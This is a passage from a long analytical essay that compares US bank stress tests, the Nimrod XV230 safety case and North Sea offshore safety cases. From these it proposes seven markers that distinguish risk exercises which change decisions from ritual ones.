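The calculation follows the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), which counts the dividends planned for the fourth to seventh quarters of the projection but not planned share buybacks. If the bank returned the same $2 billion through buybacks instead of dividends, its buffer would be 3%. The formula had not changed by October 2026, although from 2028 the Fed will average the fall in the ratio over two tests.

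With a buffer of 3.5%, the bank needs a ratio above 8% to avoid limits on its payouts. (The eight largest banks must also hold a surcharge.) The eCFR's *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, from the government's online rulebook, gives limits that tighten in four steps. For this bank, they work out as follows, assuming that its other capital ratios are comfortably high:

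| The bank's actual capital ratio | Share of eligible income it may pay out |
|---|---|
| Above 8% | No limit |
| Above 7.125%, up to 8% | 60% |
| Above 6.25%, up to 7.125% | 40% |
| Above 5.375%, up to 6.25% | 20% |
| 5.375% or less | Nothing |

The limits cover dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses together. Eligible income is the bank's profit over the past four quarters minus what it paid out in that time, or its average quarterly profit if that is higher. A bank that earned $1 billion a quarter and paid out all of it would have $1 billion of eligible income. At the 60% step, it could pay out at most $600 million the next quarter.

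After receiving its result, a bank has two business days to check its planned payouts against the new requirement and cut them if necessary. The bank in the example still has an actual ratio of 12%, so it would not have to cut anything. For a bank like this, the requirement matters mainly when directors decide how far above 8% to stay.

### When the Fed rejected a bank's plan

The first test, in 2009, was an emergency measure. It covered 19 banking groups and found that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. Most raised it from private investors within months. The government had promised to supply the capital if they could not, which gave them a strong reason to raise it themselves.

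Dividends were a particular concern because many large banks had kept paying them during the crisis while losses mounted and the government provided emergency support. From 2011 the Fed therefore required large banks to submit capital plans, which it could object to.

A bank had to show that it could make nine quarters of planned payouts under stress and still have enough capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020). At the largest and most complex banks, the Fed also assessed how well the bank identified and measured its own risks. The Fed could object to a bank's plan on either ground (Federal Reserve, 2019).

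In March 2014 the Fed objected to five plans, including those of Citigroup and Zions, a regional bank based in Utah. Citigroup had enough capital to pass the numerical test, but the Fed found weaknesses in how the bank projected revenue and losses in parts of its global business. Citigroup had asked to buy back $6.4 billion of shares and raise its quarterly dividend from one cent to five. It had to keep the dividend at one cent and continue with a much smaller buyback. A year later the Fed accepted its new plan, and the dividend rose to five cents.

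Zions failed on the numbers. It submitted a revised plan, which the Fed accepted, and that July it sold $525 million of new shares.

Citigroup's case comes about as close as a real decision can to showing what would have happened without the test. The bank had written down what it intended to pay shareholders before it knew the result, and it did not pay that amount after the Fed refused. By contrast, historians still can't name a refinery that Shell's managers planned before a scenario presentation and cancelled after it. The Citigroup case doesn't show that the bank's directors came to share the Fed's view of its risks, but they had to act on that view anyway.

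The Fed later gave up most of this power. After the 2020 cycle, a bank that had passed several of the qualitative reviews no longer faced an objection on those grounds (Federal Reserve, 2021). The 2020 rule also replaced the yearly quantitative pass or fail with the stress capital buffer. Banks could then pay out more than planned without asking the Fed first, as long as they stayed within their capital requirements. The Fed still reviews the plans, but a bank with plenty of capital and poor risk models is less likely to lose its dividend increase than Citigroup was in 2014.

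### What banks changed

Banks have much more capital than when the tests began. The tested banks' combined capital ratio rose from 4.9% in 2009 to 12.3% in 2018, according to a 2020 Fed staff memo, in a copy from the Financial Services Forum (2025), a trade group for the largest US banks. But early 2009 was close to the low point of a financial crisis, so some recovery was likely without any tests. Regulators also raised ordinary capital requirements over the same period. The Fed credits the tests "together with stronger capital requirements", and we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

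Research on lending gives better evidence of the tests' effect because it compares tested banks with untested ones. In *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests*, Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found that tested banks reduced their supply of credit, particularly to relatively risky borrowers. But the tested banks are the largest in the country, and they may have had other reasons to become cautious after 2008.

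Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, partly avoid this problem by looking at which banks the tests affected most. Those banks moved small-business lending from riskier areas to safer ones and charged higher interest on small loans. They cut lending most in risky areas where they had no branches, and mainly raised interest rates where they had branches and presumably knew the borrowers better. Total credit to small businesses did not fall, apparently because smaller banks took over some of the lending.

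If the tests are meant to protect the biggest banks, moving risky loans off their books helps. But small businesses that have to find a new lender may not benefit, and some of the risk has only moved to banks that don't face such tests.

Europe had a similar experience in 2011, when the European Banking Authority required a group of large banks to reach a higher capital ratio. The regulator did not specify whether they should do so by raising capital or by reducing their risk-weighted assets. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) compared these banks with similar banks outside the group. The banks that had to comply reduced their risk-weighted assets instead of raising new equity, and companies that depended on them for credit grew more slowly.

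These are real changes in conduct, and they are much larger than any in the experiments on scenario workshops. Whether the banks found the scenario convincing probably mattered little. Risky loans have become more expensive to hold, so a bank may cut its lending in a risky county even if it doesn't believe that unemployment is heading for 10%.

### Learning to pass the test

A bank that knows how the Fed will calculate its stress test result can improve the result without becoming safer. Suppose two kinds of loan are equally likely to go bad in a recession, but the Fed's model projects losses of 8% on one and 4% on the other. Every bank has a reason to switch to the second kind. If they all switch and the model is wrong about those loans, its projections will be wrong for every bank at once.

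The results became predictable fairly quickly. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests and found them almost perfectly correlated. A second test that ranks the banks almost exactly as the first did provides little new information, though some of the similarity is expected because a bank with a large credit card business one year usually has one the next.

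Before 2008, a US federal regulator used a stress test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two huge companies that guarantee mortgages. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated its model of mortgage losses while the rule was in force, and that its scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both problems made the companies appear to need far less capital than they did, and the government had to take them over in September 2008.

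That test had binding consequences and still failed. It is the main precedent for worrying that a stress test will become outdated if the regulator cannot easily change it.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Banks complained that their capital requirements could jump from one year to the next for reasons they could not see. In December 2024 the Fed said it would make the tests more transparent and less volatile. According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the Fed should have to seek public comment on its scenarios.

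The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* (April 2025) argues for averaging a bank's last two stress test results. A bank whose buffer suddenly rises may have to sell new shares at a bad price or cut its lending, and averaging would spread the change over two years. In the Fed's example, a bank's capital ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points in one test and 5.5 in the next. With 1.5 points added for dividends, the bank's buffer would be 6% under averaging and 7% under the latest test alone.

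The Fed estimated that two-year averaging would have reduced the yearly movement in buffers by about 17% between 2019 and 2024, and by about 44% at the eight largest banks. Averaging over three years would have reduced it by roughly 40% overall. The Fed rejected that option because the buffers would respond too slowly when a bank took on more risk. It acknowledged that two-year averaging has the same drawback to a lesser degree.

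The Fed also expected averaging to leave requirements about the same overall. But many banks keep extra capital in case their requirement rises, and the Fed wrote that they might keep less of it once the requirement became steadier. It presented this as a benefit because banks could lend more, although they would also have less capital to absorb losses.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on each year's scenarios. It would release draft scenarios by 15 October and final ones by 15 February, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). Supporters say that publishing the models would let outsiders find mistakes in them, and that a bank should be able to see the basis for a rule that restricts its dividends. The second argument is reasonable, but it would be much harder to make if the test restricted nothing.

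But publishing the scenarios early can also help banks prepare for the test rather than for real losses. Banks saw the draft 2026 scenarios in October 2025, and the test used their balance sheets from the end of December. In between, a bank could have sold some of the assets that lost the most value in the scenario, then bought them back in January. The Fed's final rules also change the test's calendar, so banks may have less opportunity to do this in later tests.

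In February 2026 the Fed voted to keep every bank's existing buffer until 2027, so it could first consider public comments on the models. Michael Barr, a member of its board, voted against this. He wrote in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that the buffers would be outdated and that opening the models to comment was already making the tests "stagnate".

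The 2026 test therefore went ahead with its usual scenario and projections, but its results did not change any bank's buffer. The Fed usually asks banks to wait two business days after receiving their results before announcing payouts, but in 2026 it told them they could announce at any time.

Barr also objected that changes to the models had made the test milder. The Fed says the models are largely unchanged, apart from limited adjustments it had already used in 2025. The projected fall in the banks' combined ratio has shrunk, from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. The Fed's breakdown for 2026 shows that projected loan losses rose, but higher interest income more than made up for that. The group of banks also grew from 22 to 32, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 are not perfectly comparable.

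A bank with a result of 1.6 points would need planned dividends worth more than 0.9% of its risk-weighted assets before its buffer rose above the 2.5% floor. If its dividends are below that level, doing slightly better or worse in the test doesn't change how much capital it must hold.

In the Levy Economics Institute's critique, Juan Matias De Lucchi says he thinks the milder results are misleading. High interest rates increase a bank's income but reduce the market value of the bonds it already owns. The test counts the extra income but only part of the loss on the bonds. The scenarios also always assume that interest rates fall in a recession, so they leave out one in which inflation keeps rates high. De Lucchi points out that averaging makes requirements slightly stricter while results are improving, but if results start to worsen, it will delay the increase in capital just when banks need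 it.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted both sets of changes by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that the Fed expects the changes to halve how much requirements move each year, and that bank groups welcomed them as an aid to more careful planning. The same article notes that after all the banks passed the 2026 test, they paid out more to shareholders than ever before. The freeze did not necessarily cause this, because the banks' revenue had also been growing.

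Some of the strongest critics of the changes would prefer a test with fewer automatic consequences. Barr favours making the stress tests non-binding and raising ordinary capital requirements instead, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, was a staff contact for the April 2025 proposal. He now says the tests are increasingly hollow and that the Fed should use them to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions rather than to set capital.

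Supervisors could then change the scenario every year without giving banks time to prepare or grounds to sue. But a bank that did badly would face no automatic limit on its dividends, so the result would matter only if a supervisor was willing to press the bank to change.

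## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Eighteen months earlier, Britain's Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate. He interviewed many of the people involved and read minutes of their meetings, so *The Nimrod Review* (2009) rests on much better evidence than Wack's recollections of Shell. Its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

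### What caused the fire

XV230 entered service in 1969 with a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air for starting the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace, which later became BAE Systems, added an air-conditioning unit that took hot air from the duct during flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent mid-air refuelling equipment. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could then run back along the outside of the aircraft, seep in through the joints and collect in a bay next to the hot duct.

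Haddon-Cave considered this the most likely source of the fuel, and a leak from a fuel coupling the next most likely. Nobody can be certain, because enemy forces cut short the search of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But he had no doubt that the hot-air ducting ignited the fuel.

If he was right about the overflow, no part of the aircraft had failed. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that Britain set up after the Review, points out that the crew flew XV230 correctly, engineers maintained it correctly, and the duct and the fuel valve worked as designed. An ordinary inspection would therefore have found nothing to repair. To find the danger, someone had to consider how three changes made over twenty years worked together, and a safety case should reveal that kind of problem.

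### Who wrote it and who accepted it

Work on the safety case began in April 2001, and in September 2002 new regulations made such documents compulsory for military aircraft. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, in which it had to identify and assess the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team accepted that work and carried out the third phase, which dealt with the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

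BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the cross-feed duct (H73) was in both groups. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work.

Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The unfinished list could still have been useful if BAE had disclosed this, because the project team would have known how much work remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important meeting, and later approved the work without reading any of the reports.

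The project team then had to judge the remaining risks itself. It rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several errors in the safety case that made a fire seem less likely or less dangerous:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in the affected area | That area had no such equipment |
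| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the hot-air ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

People who flew or serviced Nimrods could probably have corrected most of these claims quickly. But Haddon-Cave found that crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, did not know the original safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

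The claim about fire equipment may have made the safety case worse than none. An engineer worried about H73 could have read it and wrongly concluded that a fire in that area would go out.

### The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributed much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People saw the safety case as a way to document what they thought they already knew, so the work became largely a box-ticking exercise.

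Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it sounds. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, so most of the aircraft's history provides little evidence about the danger from that equipment. The fleet had also lost several aircraft in other kinds of accident, including one whose crew had to ditch in the sea after a fire they could not put out.

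This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Many of those who assumed the Nimrod was safe probably acted in good faith, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE deliberately withheld information is more serious.

The project team was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a target to cut the costs of the military's logistics organisation by 20% over about five years. A former senior RAF officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Delays to the Nimrod's replacement forced the team to keep old aircraft flying longer, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for them.

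An internal review in 1998 had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten the fleet's safety. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them. He singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of military logistics.

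### When the outcome could have been different

The RAF's actions after the crash show what it could have done earlier. The RAF suspended mid-air refuelling of Nimrods and stopped using some of their hot-air systems, according to the aviation news service AIN (2008). These restrictions presumably made long missions harder, but they required neither a new aircraft nor a redesign.

BAE had the first opportunity to prompt such a decision when it assessed H73, but its staff did not assess the hazard properly. If they had asked a crew how often the duct was hot, they would have learned that it was hot throughout the flight. They might then have recommended restrictions or a modification.

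The project team could have refused to accept BAE's work at the handover in 2004, and had good reason to. But neither the team nor QinetiQ's representatives seem to have understood how much BAE had left unfinished, even though QinetiQ's advice was supposed to prevent such a misunderstanding. Once the team had to rate H73 itself, it could have asked for a new analysis or stopped the refuelling, but its "Tolerable" rating made either step seem unnecessary.

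In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The project team could still have reassessed the danger from hot-air ducts.

George Baber, who had led the project team, told an inquest in 2008 that the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if it had known what it had since learned. His evidence appears in a BBC report copied into a pilots' forum, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He and Haddon-Cave were judging with hindsight. A better safety case might have described the fire risk accurately, and a ministry short of aircraft during two wars might still have accepted that risk. But the RAF managed with the restrictions after 2006, while the war in Afghanistan continued, so it could probably have managed with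 them in 2004 too.

Nimrods were flying over Iraq and Afghanistan while BAE and the ministry worked on the safety case. The safety case could have changed something only if someone had used it to restrict aircraft in daily use. An open hazard in it did not automatically restrict flights, whereas a bank that falls short of its capital requirement automatically faces limits on its dividends.

### How the companies responded

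On the day the Review was published, BAE emailed reporters that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ said it would take time to digest the report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE had a point about the source of the fuel, but the Review's criticisms of the safety case did not depend on it.

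In a fuller statement, BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, apologised "unreservedly", and said it had already acted on the lessons. This admission was narrower than Haddon-Cave's charge that the company had deliberately kept information from its customer. Three weeks later, the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) issued a press release, *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), which suggests that the company's acceptance had limits.

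QinetiQ appointed a former High Court judge to oversee its own investigation, as it announced in *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*. The ministry apologised and accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations.

### Reforming safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how organisations produced them. He proposed that the ministry write them itself, make them shorter and focus on the most serious dangers. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe may not look hard for reasons it isn't. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles, which include making the documents succinct and easy to understand. Haddon-Cave (2017) was still arguing for reform in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

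He also criticised safety cases more generally. He said consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor". Auditors checked that people had followed the process, but seldom asked whether the argument was sound. Small hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones.

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave endorsed, described another way that safety cases fail. If engineers begin one after finishing a design, they may discover a problem that is too expensive to fix. They then write an "apologetic" safety case, in which they admit that something does not work as intended and explain why this is acceptable. Kelly recommended starting early, while engineers can still use the findings to change the design. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint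 about AI safety cases.

Britain's military regulator adopted much of this advice, though not the new name. Its manual says the argument matters more than the document, and makes operators responsible for managing their own risks. But the manual reports that "all too often" safety cases were still collections of evidence with no clear argument connecting it, so the problem evidently continued for some years after the Review.

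### The evidence from offshore oil

The best-known example of safety cases working comes from the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. From 30 November 1995, companies could not legally operate an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. No outside regulator had that power over Nimrod's safety case.

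The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs by the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. The survey behind these figures covered repairs and modifications to installations as well as paperwork. So companies made some physical changes to comply, although the main findings do not give the number.

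The evaluation credits the safety cases more with changes in management than with physical changes. Researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for HSE. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. One company called the regulations a "happy coincidence", because it had been changing its management anyway.

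Companies had made most of the immediate engineering changes because of Piper Alpha itself, their own analyses, or earlier rules, particularly a 1989 requirement for emergency valves on pipelines. Those valves are important safety equipment, but they came before the safety case regulations, so they cannot be evidence for them. Most managers thought the changes in attitudes and procedures mattered more than the new equipment. Many also valued the required risk calculations, which had revealed some risks they had not known about and helped them plan maintenance.

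HSE reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". It based this partly on risk figures from a limited number of the companies' own safety cases, which were calculated rather than drawn from accident records. The Nimrod's fuel-leak estimate shows how wrong such calculations can be. HSE was also judging its own regulations, though it hired outside researchers for the surveys so that companies would speak frankly.

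A later estimate, published in 2000, does consider accidents. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian risk-assessment company, compared North Sea losses with those predicted from past accident rates (cited in Zotov, 2021, *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*). The estimated savings were more than twice the total cost of the safety cases. But this counts the whole improvement as a benefit of safety cases, including any part that came from the new valves or from the shock of Piper Alpha. Safety cases are accepted practice in several industries, but some researchers have found little evidence of how well they work as a tool for regulators (Sujan, 2016).

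## Markers that tell a used exercise from a ritual one

A stress test made Citigroup give up a dividend increase in 2014, while managers at Phoedrus could barely remember their risk map. Comparing the six cases from outside AI suggests seven markers that tend to separate an exercise people used from one they only performed:

1. The company holds the exercise before the decision, while it can still choose differently.
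2. The exercise concerns a named choice, such as whether to launch a product in May, and not just a topic such as product safety.
3. The company has written down in advance what it will do if the result is bad.
4. The people running the exercise can really return a bad result.
5. Someone with the power to stop the plan must answer the findings.
6. Each finding that needs work gets an owner, money and a date.
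7. Outsiders can check what the exercise found and what the company did about it.

The evidence for them is uneven, and every marker except the sixth has at least one case that counts against it.

| Marker | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision | Citigroup submitted its payout plan before it knew the result. The RAF was already flying Nimrods during the work on the safety case, and nobody restricted them. | North Sea companies modified some installations that were already operating. | A regulator's record and a single inquiry. No experiment varied the timing. |
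| 2. Named choice | Pre-mortem teams that had to list changes to a plan produced better ones. People who were free to change nothing were no more likely to act. | The freight workshops rated specific investments, with no reported effect on spending. Some bank risk officers influenced strategy without a role in formal planning. | Experimental, but only by comparing separate experiments. |
| 3. Written response | US banks that fell short had to limit payouts, and tested banks cut risky lending. | The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was binding and still failed. Klein's teams changed their plans without any rule. | Correlational, plus Citigroup's record. |
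| 4. Bad result possible | In 2009 the Fed found ten of 19 banks short of capital, and most soon raised it. People working on the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was safe. | Wack's 1972 scenarios gave a clear warning, and most of Shell's decision centres did not act on it. | A regulator's record and a single inquiry. |
| 5. Answer from someone with power | Banks with stronger risk officers and board committees did better in 2008. | A serious risk programme did not change recommendations in the appliance experiment. The Nimrod project team could have stopped the refuelling and did not. | Correlational. The one experiment found no effect. |
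| 6. Owner, money and date | Virgilio set money aside for risks its units had missed. Many of the Nimrod's open hazards had only a vague recommendation for more work. | None clearly, though Michael Power's critique implies that a register can name owners just to satisfy auditors. | A study of three companies and a single inquiry. |
| 7. Outside checks | Banks could not dispute the Fed's result privately and then ignore it. North Sea installations needed a regulator's acceptance. | QinetiQ approved the Nimrod work without reading the reports. | Correlational, plus a single inquiry. |

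### Where the support is weak

Several markers usually appeared together. Before 2020, the Fed's tests had most of the seven, while Phoedrus's risk map had almost none. The cases therefore can't show whether adopting only one marker, such as giving every finding a budget, would change a company's decisions.

Two markers depend more on logic than on the cases. An exercise can't have changed a decision if it was held afterward, or if it would have ended in a pass whatever it found. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives assurance even when none is warranted.

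A safety review that passes nearly every product provides little evidence that those products are safe. Suppose one product in ten is dangerous, and a company's review passes 99% of the safe products and 95% of the dangerous ones. A product that passes still has a 9.6% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 10% chance it had before the review. If the review passed only 20% of the dangerous products, a pass would lower the chance to 2.2%.

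The fifth marker needs a qualification, because making people answerable does not reliably improve their judgment. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warns that accountability "is no panacea", and the psychologist Philip Tetlock said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not help. People think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect, if they don't know that audience's views, and if they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

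Staff often know what their boss wants. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. So an exercise that reports to a chief executive who has publicly promised a launch date may satisfy the fifth marker, but staff may still soften their findings.

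The best evidence for outside checks comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there needed a pollution audit each year, but they chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

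The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a different system. Each of these plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random sample of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

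This is stronger evidence than anything in the table, because it is a randomised experiment in which real companies changed their behaviour. But the researchers tested the four changes as one package, so they can't say which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the chance that a new product will cause a disaster. Still, the experiment suggests that an outside check deserves less credit if the company picks and pays the checker.

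### When a bad result costs too much

The third and fourth markers can work against each other. If a company promises in advance to act on a bad result, managers can't decide afterwards that the result was unimportant. But if the promised action is very expensive, the people running the exercise have a reason to avoid that result.

A stricter rule can produce less action if it makes people reluctant to report problems. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review team discovers a serious fault in a product. If the rule requires the company to cancel the product, the team calls the fault serious only 20% of the time. Even if managers always obey, the fault changes the plan in only 20% of cases. If the rule instead requires the company to delay the launch by four weeks and repair the fault, the team reports it 90% of the time and managers obey in 80% of those cases, so the plan changes 72%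 of the time.

English juries seem to have behaved this way. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) uses trial records from London's Old Bailey, covering a period when Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times. Abolition raised the chance of a conviction by 22 percentage points, according to *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. The penalty apparently influenced jurors even though they were supposed to decide only whether the accused was guilty.

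Assessors inside a company may feel more pressure than jurors did, since a bad result can cost their colleagues a bonus or the company a contract. But a numerical test leaves them less room to be lenient than a verdict does, unless they can also choose the assumptions behind the number.

Governments face the same problem with banks. European authorities ran stress tests at about the same time as the first American ones but did not publish results for individual banks, and many people did not believe the tests, according to the World Economic Forum's *What can we learn from the success of US bank stress tests?* (2015). In a model by Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017), bad news about a bank can start a run on it, so a government is more likely to hold an informative test if it can afford a rescue. By the same reasoning, an honest safety review is probably less risky for a company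 with plenty of cash than for one that needs next month's launch to pay its staff.

One remedy is to have several consequences of increasing severity. The limits on US banks' payouts, for example, tighten as the shortfall grows. Aircraft use can also be limited. Haddon-Cave endorsed a point made by the York safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that users normally receive a system with limits on how they may operate it. The RAF imposed such a limit when it suspended mid-air refuelling after the Nimrod crash.

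Another remedy is to give the assessment to people who lose nothing from a bad result, as in Gujarat. Both remedies have drawbacks. If the consequence is very mild, the assessment may not be worth doing, and independent assessors may know less about the product than the people who built it.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to keep their voluntary promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, which supports the seventh marker. But they were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions.

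That second finding seems to count against written consequences, but it is about why a company adopts a policy, while the third marker is about what happens after a bad result. Sites that act under threat may also differ from other sites. Short and Toffel found that sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

### Checklists that already exist

European insurance law contains a list with much the same purpose. An insurer can use its own risk model to calculate its required capital, but an article called *Use test* requires it to show that the model is widely used and important in running the company. *Support of decision-making and integration with risk management*, in the online rulebook of the European insurance regulator, EIOPA, gives nine conditions. Among other things, the model must support relevant decisions, including business strategy, and the board or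 its equivalent must discuss the results regularly. The company must also use the model to estimate how possible decisions would affect its risks, and the results must "trigger risk management actions where relevant".

These conditions resemble the markers for a named choice, a written response and an answer from someone with power. They are looser on the written response, since a company could argue that no action was relevant. But they require more regular use, so an insurer that runs its model for the regulator every quarter can't consult it for business decisions only once a year.

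A guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation lists common faults in nuclear safety cases. Some companies decide first and then have the justification "tagged on" at the end. Some safety cases reflect a "good news culture" that plays down uncertainty, or move unsolved problems into an action plan without firm dates. These faults correspond to the first, fourth and sixth markers. The guide draws on *The Nimrod Review*, so it is only partly independent of the six cases, but the regulator says the list reflects its own experience.

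Both the nuclear guide and Haddon-Cave's lists include whether the people who operate the system took part, which the seven markers leave out. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint about railway safety cases at an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, where a railway inspector said that having outside consultants write them was "completely ineffective".

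Operator involvement mainly affects how good an exercise is, while the seven markers indicate whether anyone used it. An organisation could score well on all seven and still act on a bad analysis, as the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did.

### Scoring an exercise

Each marker gets one of four scores:

- **Present**: dated documents or well-placed witnesses show that the company met the marker in full.
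- **Partly present**: the company met it for only part of the decision, or in words that let managers avoid it.
- **Absent**: the evidence shows that the company did not meet it.
- **Cannot be told from public documents**: the company may have met it, but outsiders can't know.

The scores should not be added up, because meeting six markers can't make up for an exercise that could not have produced a bad result. A company also shouldn't lose credit for keeping a meeting private, or gain credit for saying that the meeting went well.

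Suppose a company has already sent 40,000 baby monitors to shops for a launch on 15 October, and holds a pre-mortem on 1 October. Nine people write down why the launch "failed", and three mention that the monitor goes silent, without warning the parents, whenever the home router restarts. The head of product, who can postpone the launch, has to reply to them in writing. An engineer gets money for a contractor and a deadline of 12 October to fix the software. On launch day, the company writes on its blog only that the team "held a rigorous pre-mortem of the launch and acted on what it learned".

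| Marker | Score from the internal records | Score from the blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision | Partly present: too late to change the hardware cheaply | Cannot be told |
| 2. Named choice | Present | Present |
| 3. Written response | Absent | Cannot be told |
| 4. Bad result possible | Present | Cannot be told |
| 5. Answer from someone with power | Present | Cannot be told |
| 6. Owner, money and date | Present | Cannot be told |
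| 7. Outside checks | Absent | Absent |

The scores still don't prove that the pre-mortem changed anything. To find out, an investigator might check the engineers' list of known faults. If a tester had reported the silent monitor in August, and everyone had treated it as minor until 2 October, the pre-mortem probably caused the repair. It probably didn't influence the decision to launch, because the company had already stocked the shops. It could have influenced that decision if the company had held it in June, before the factory order.

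The company could also have promised to cancel the launch if anyone found a fault that silenced the monitor. That promise would have supplied the third marker, but the three people might then have described the fault as "occasional connection problems".

### Objections to the markers

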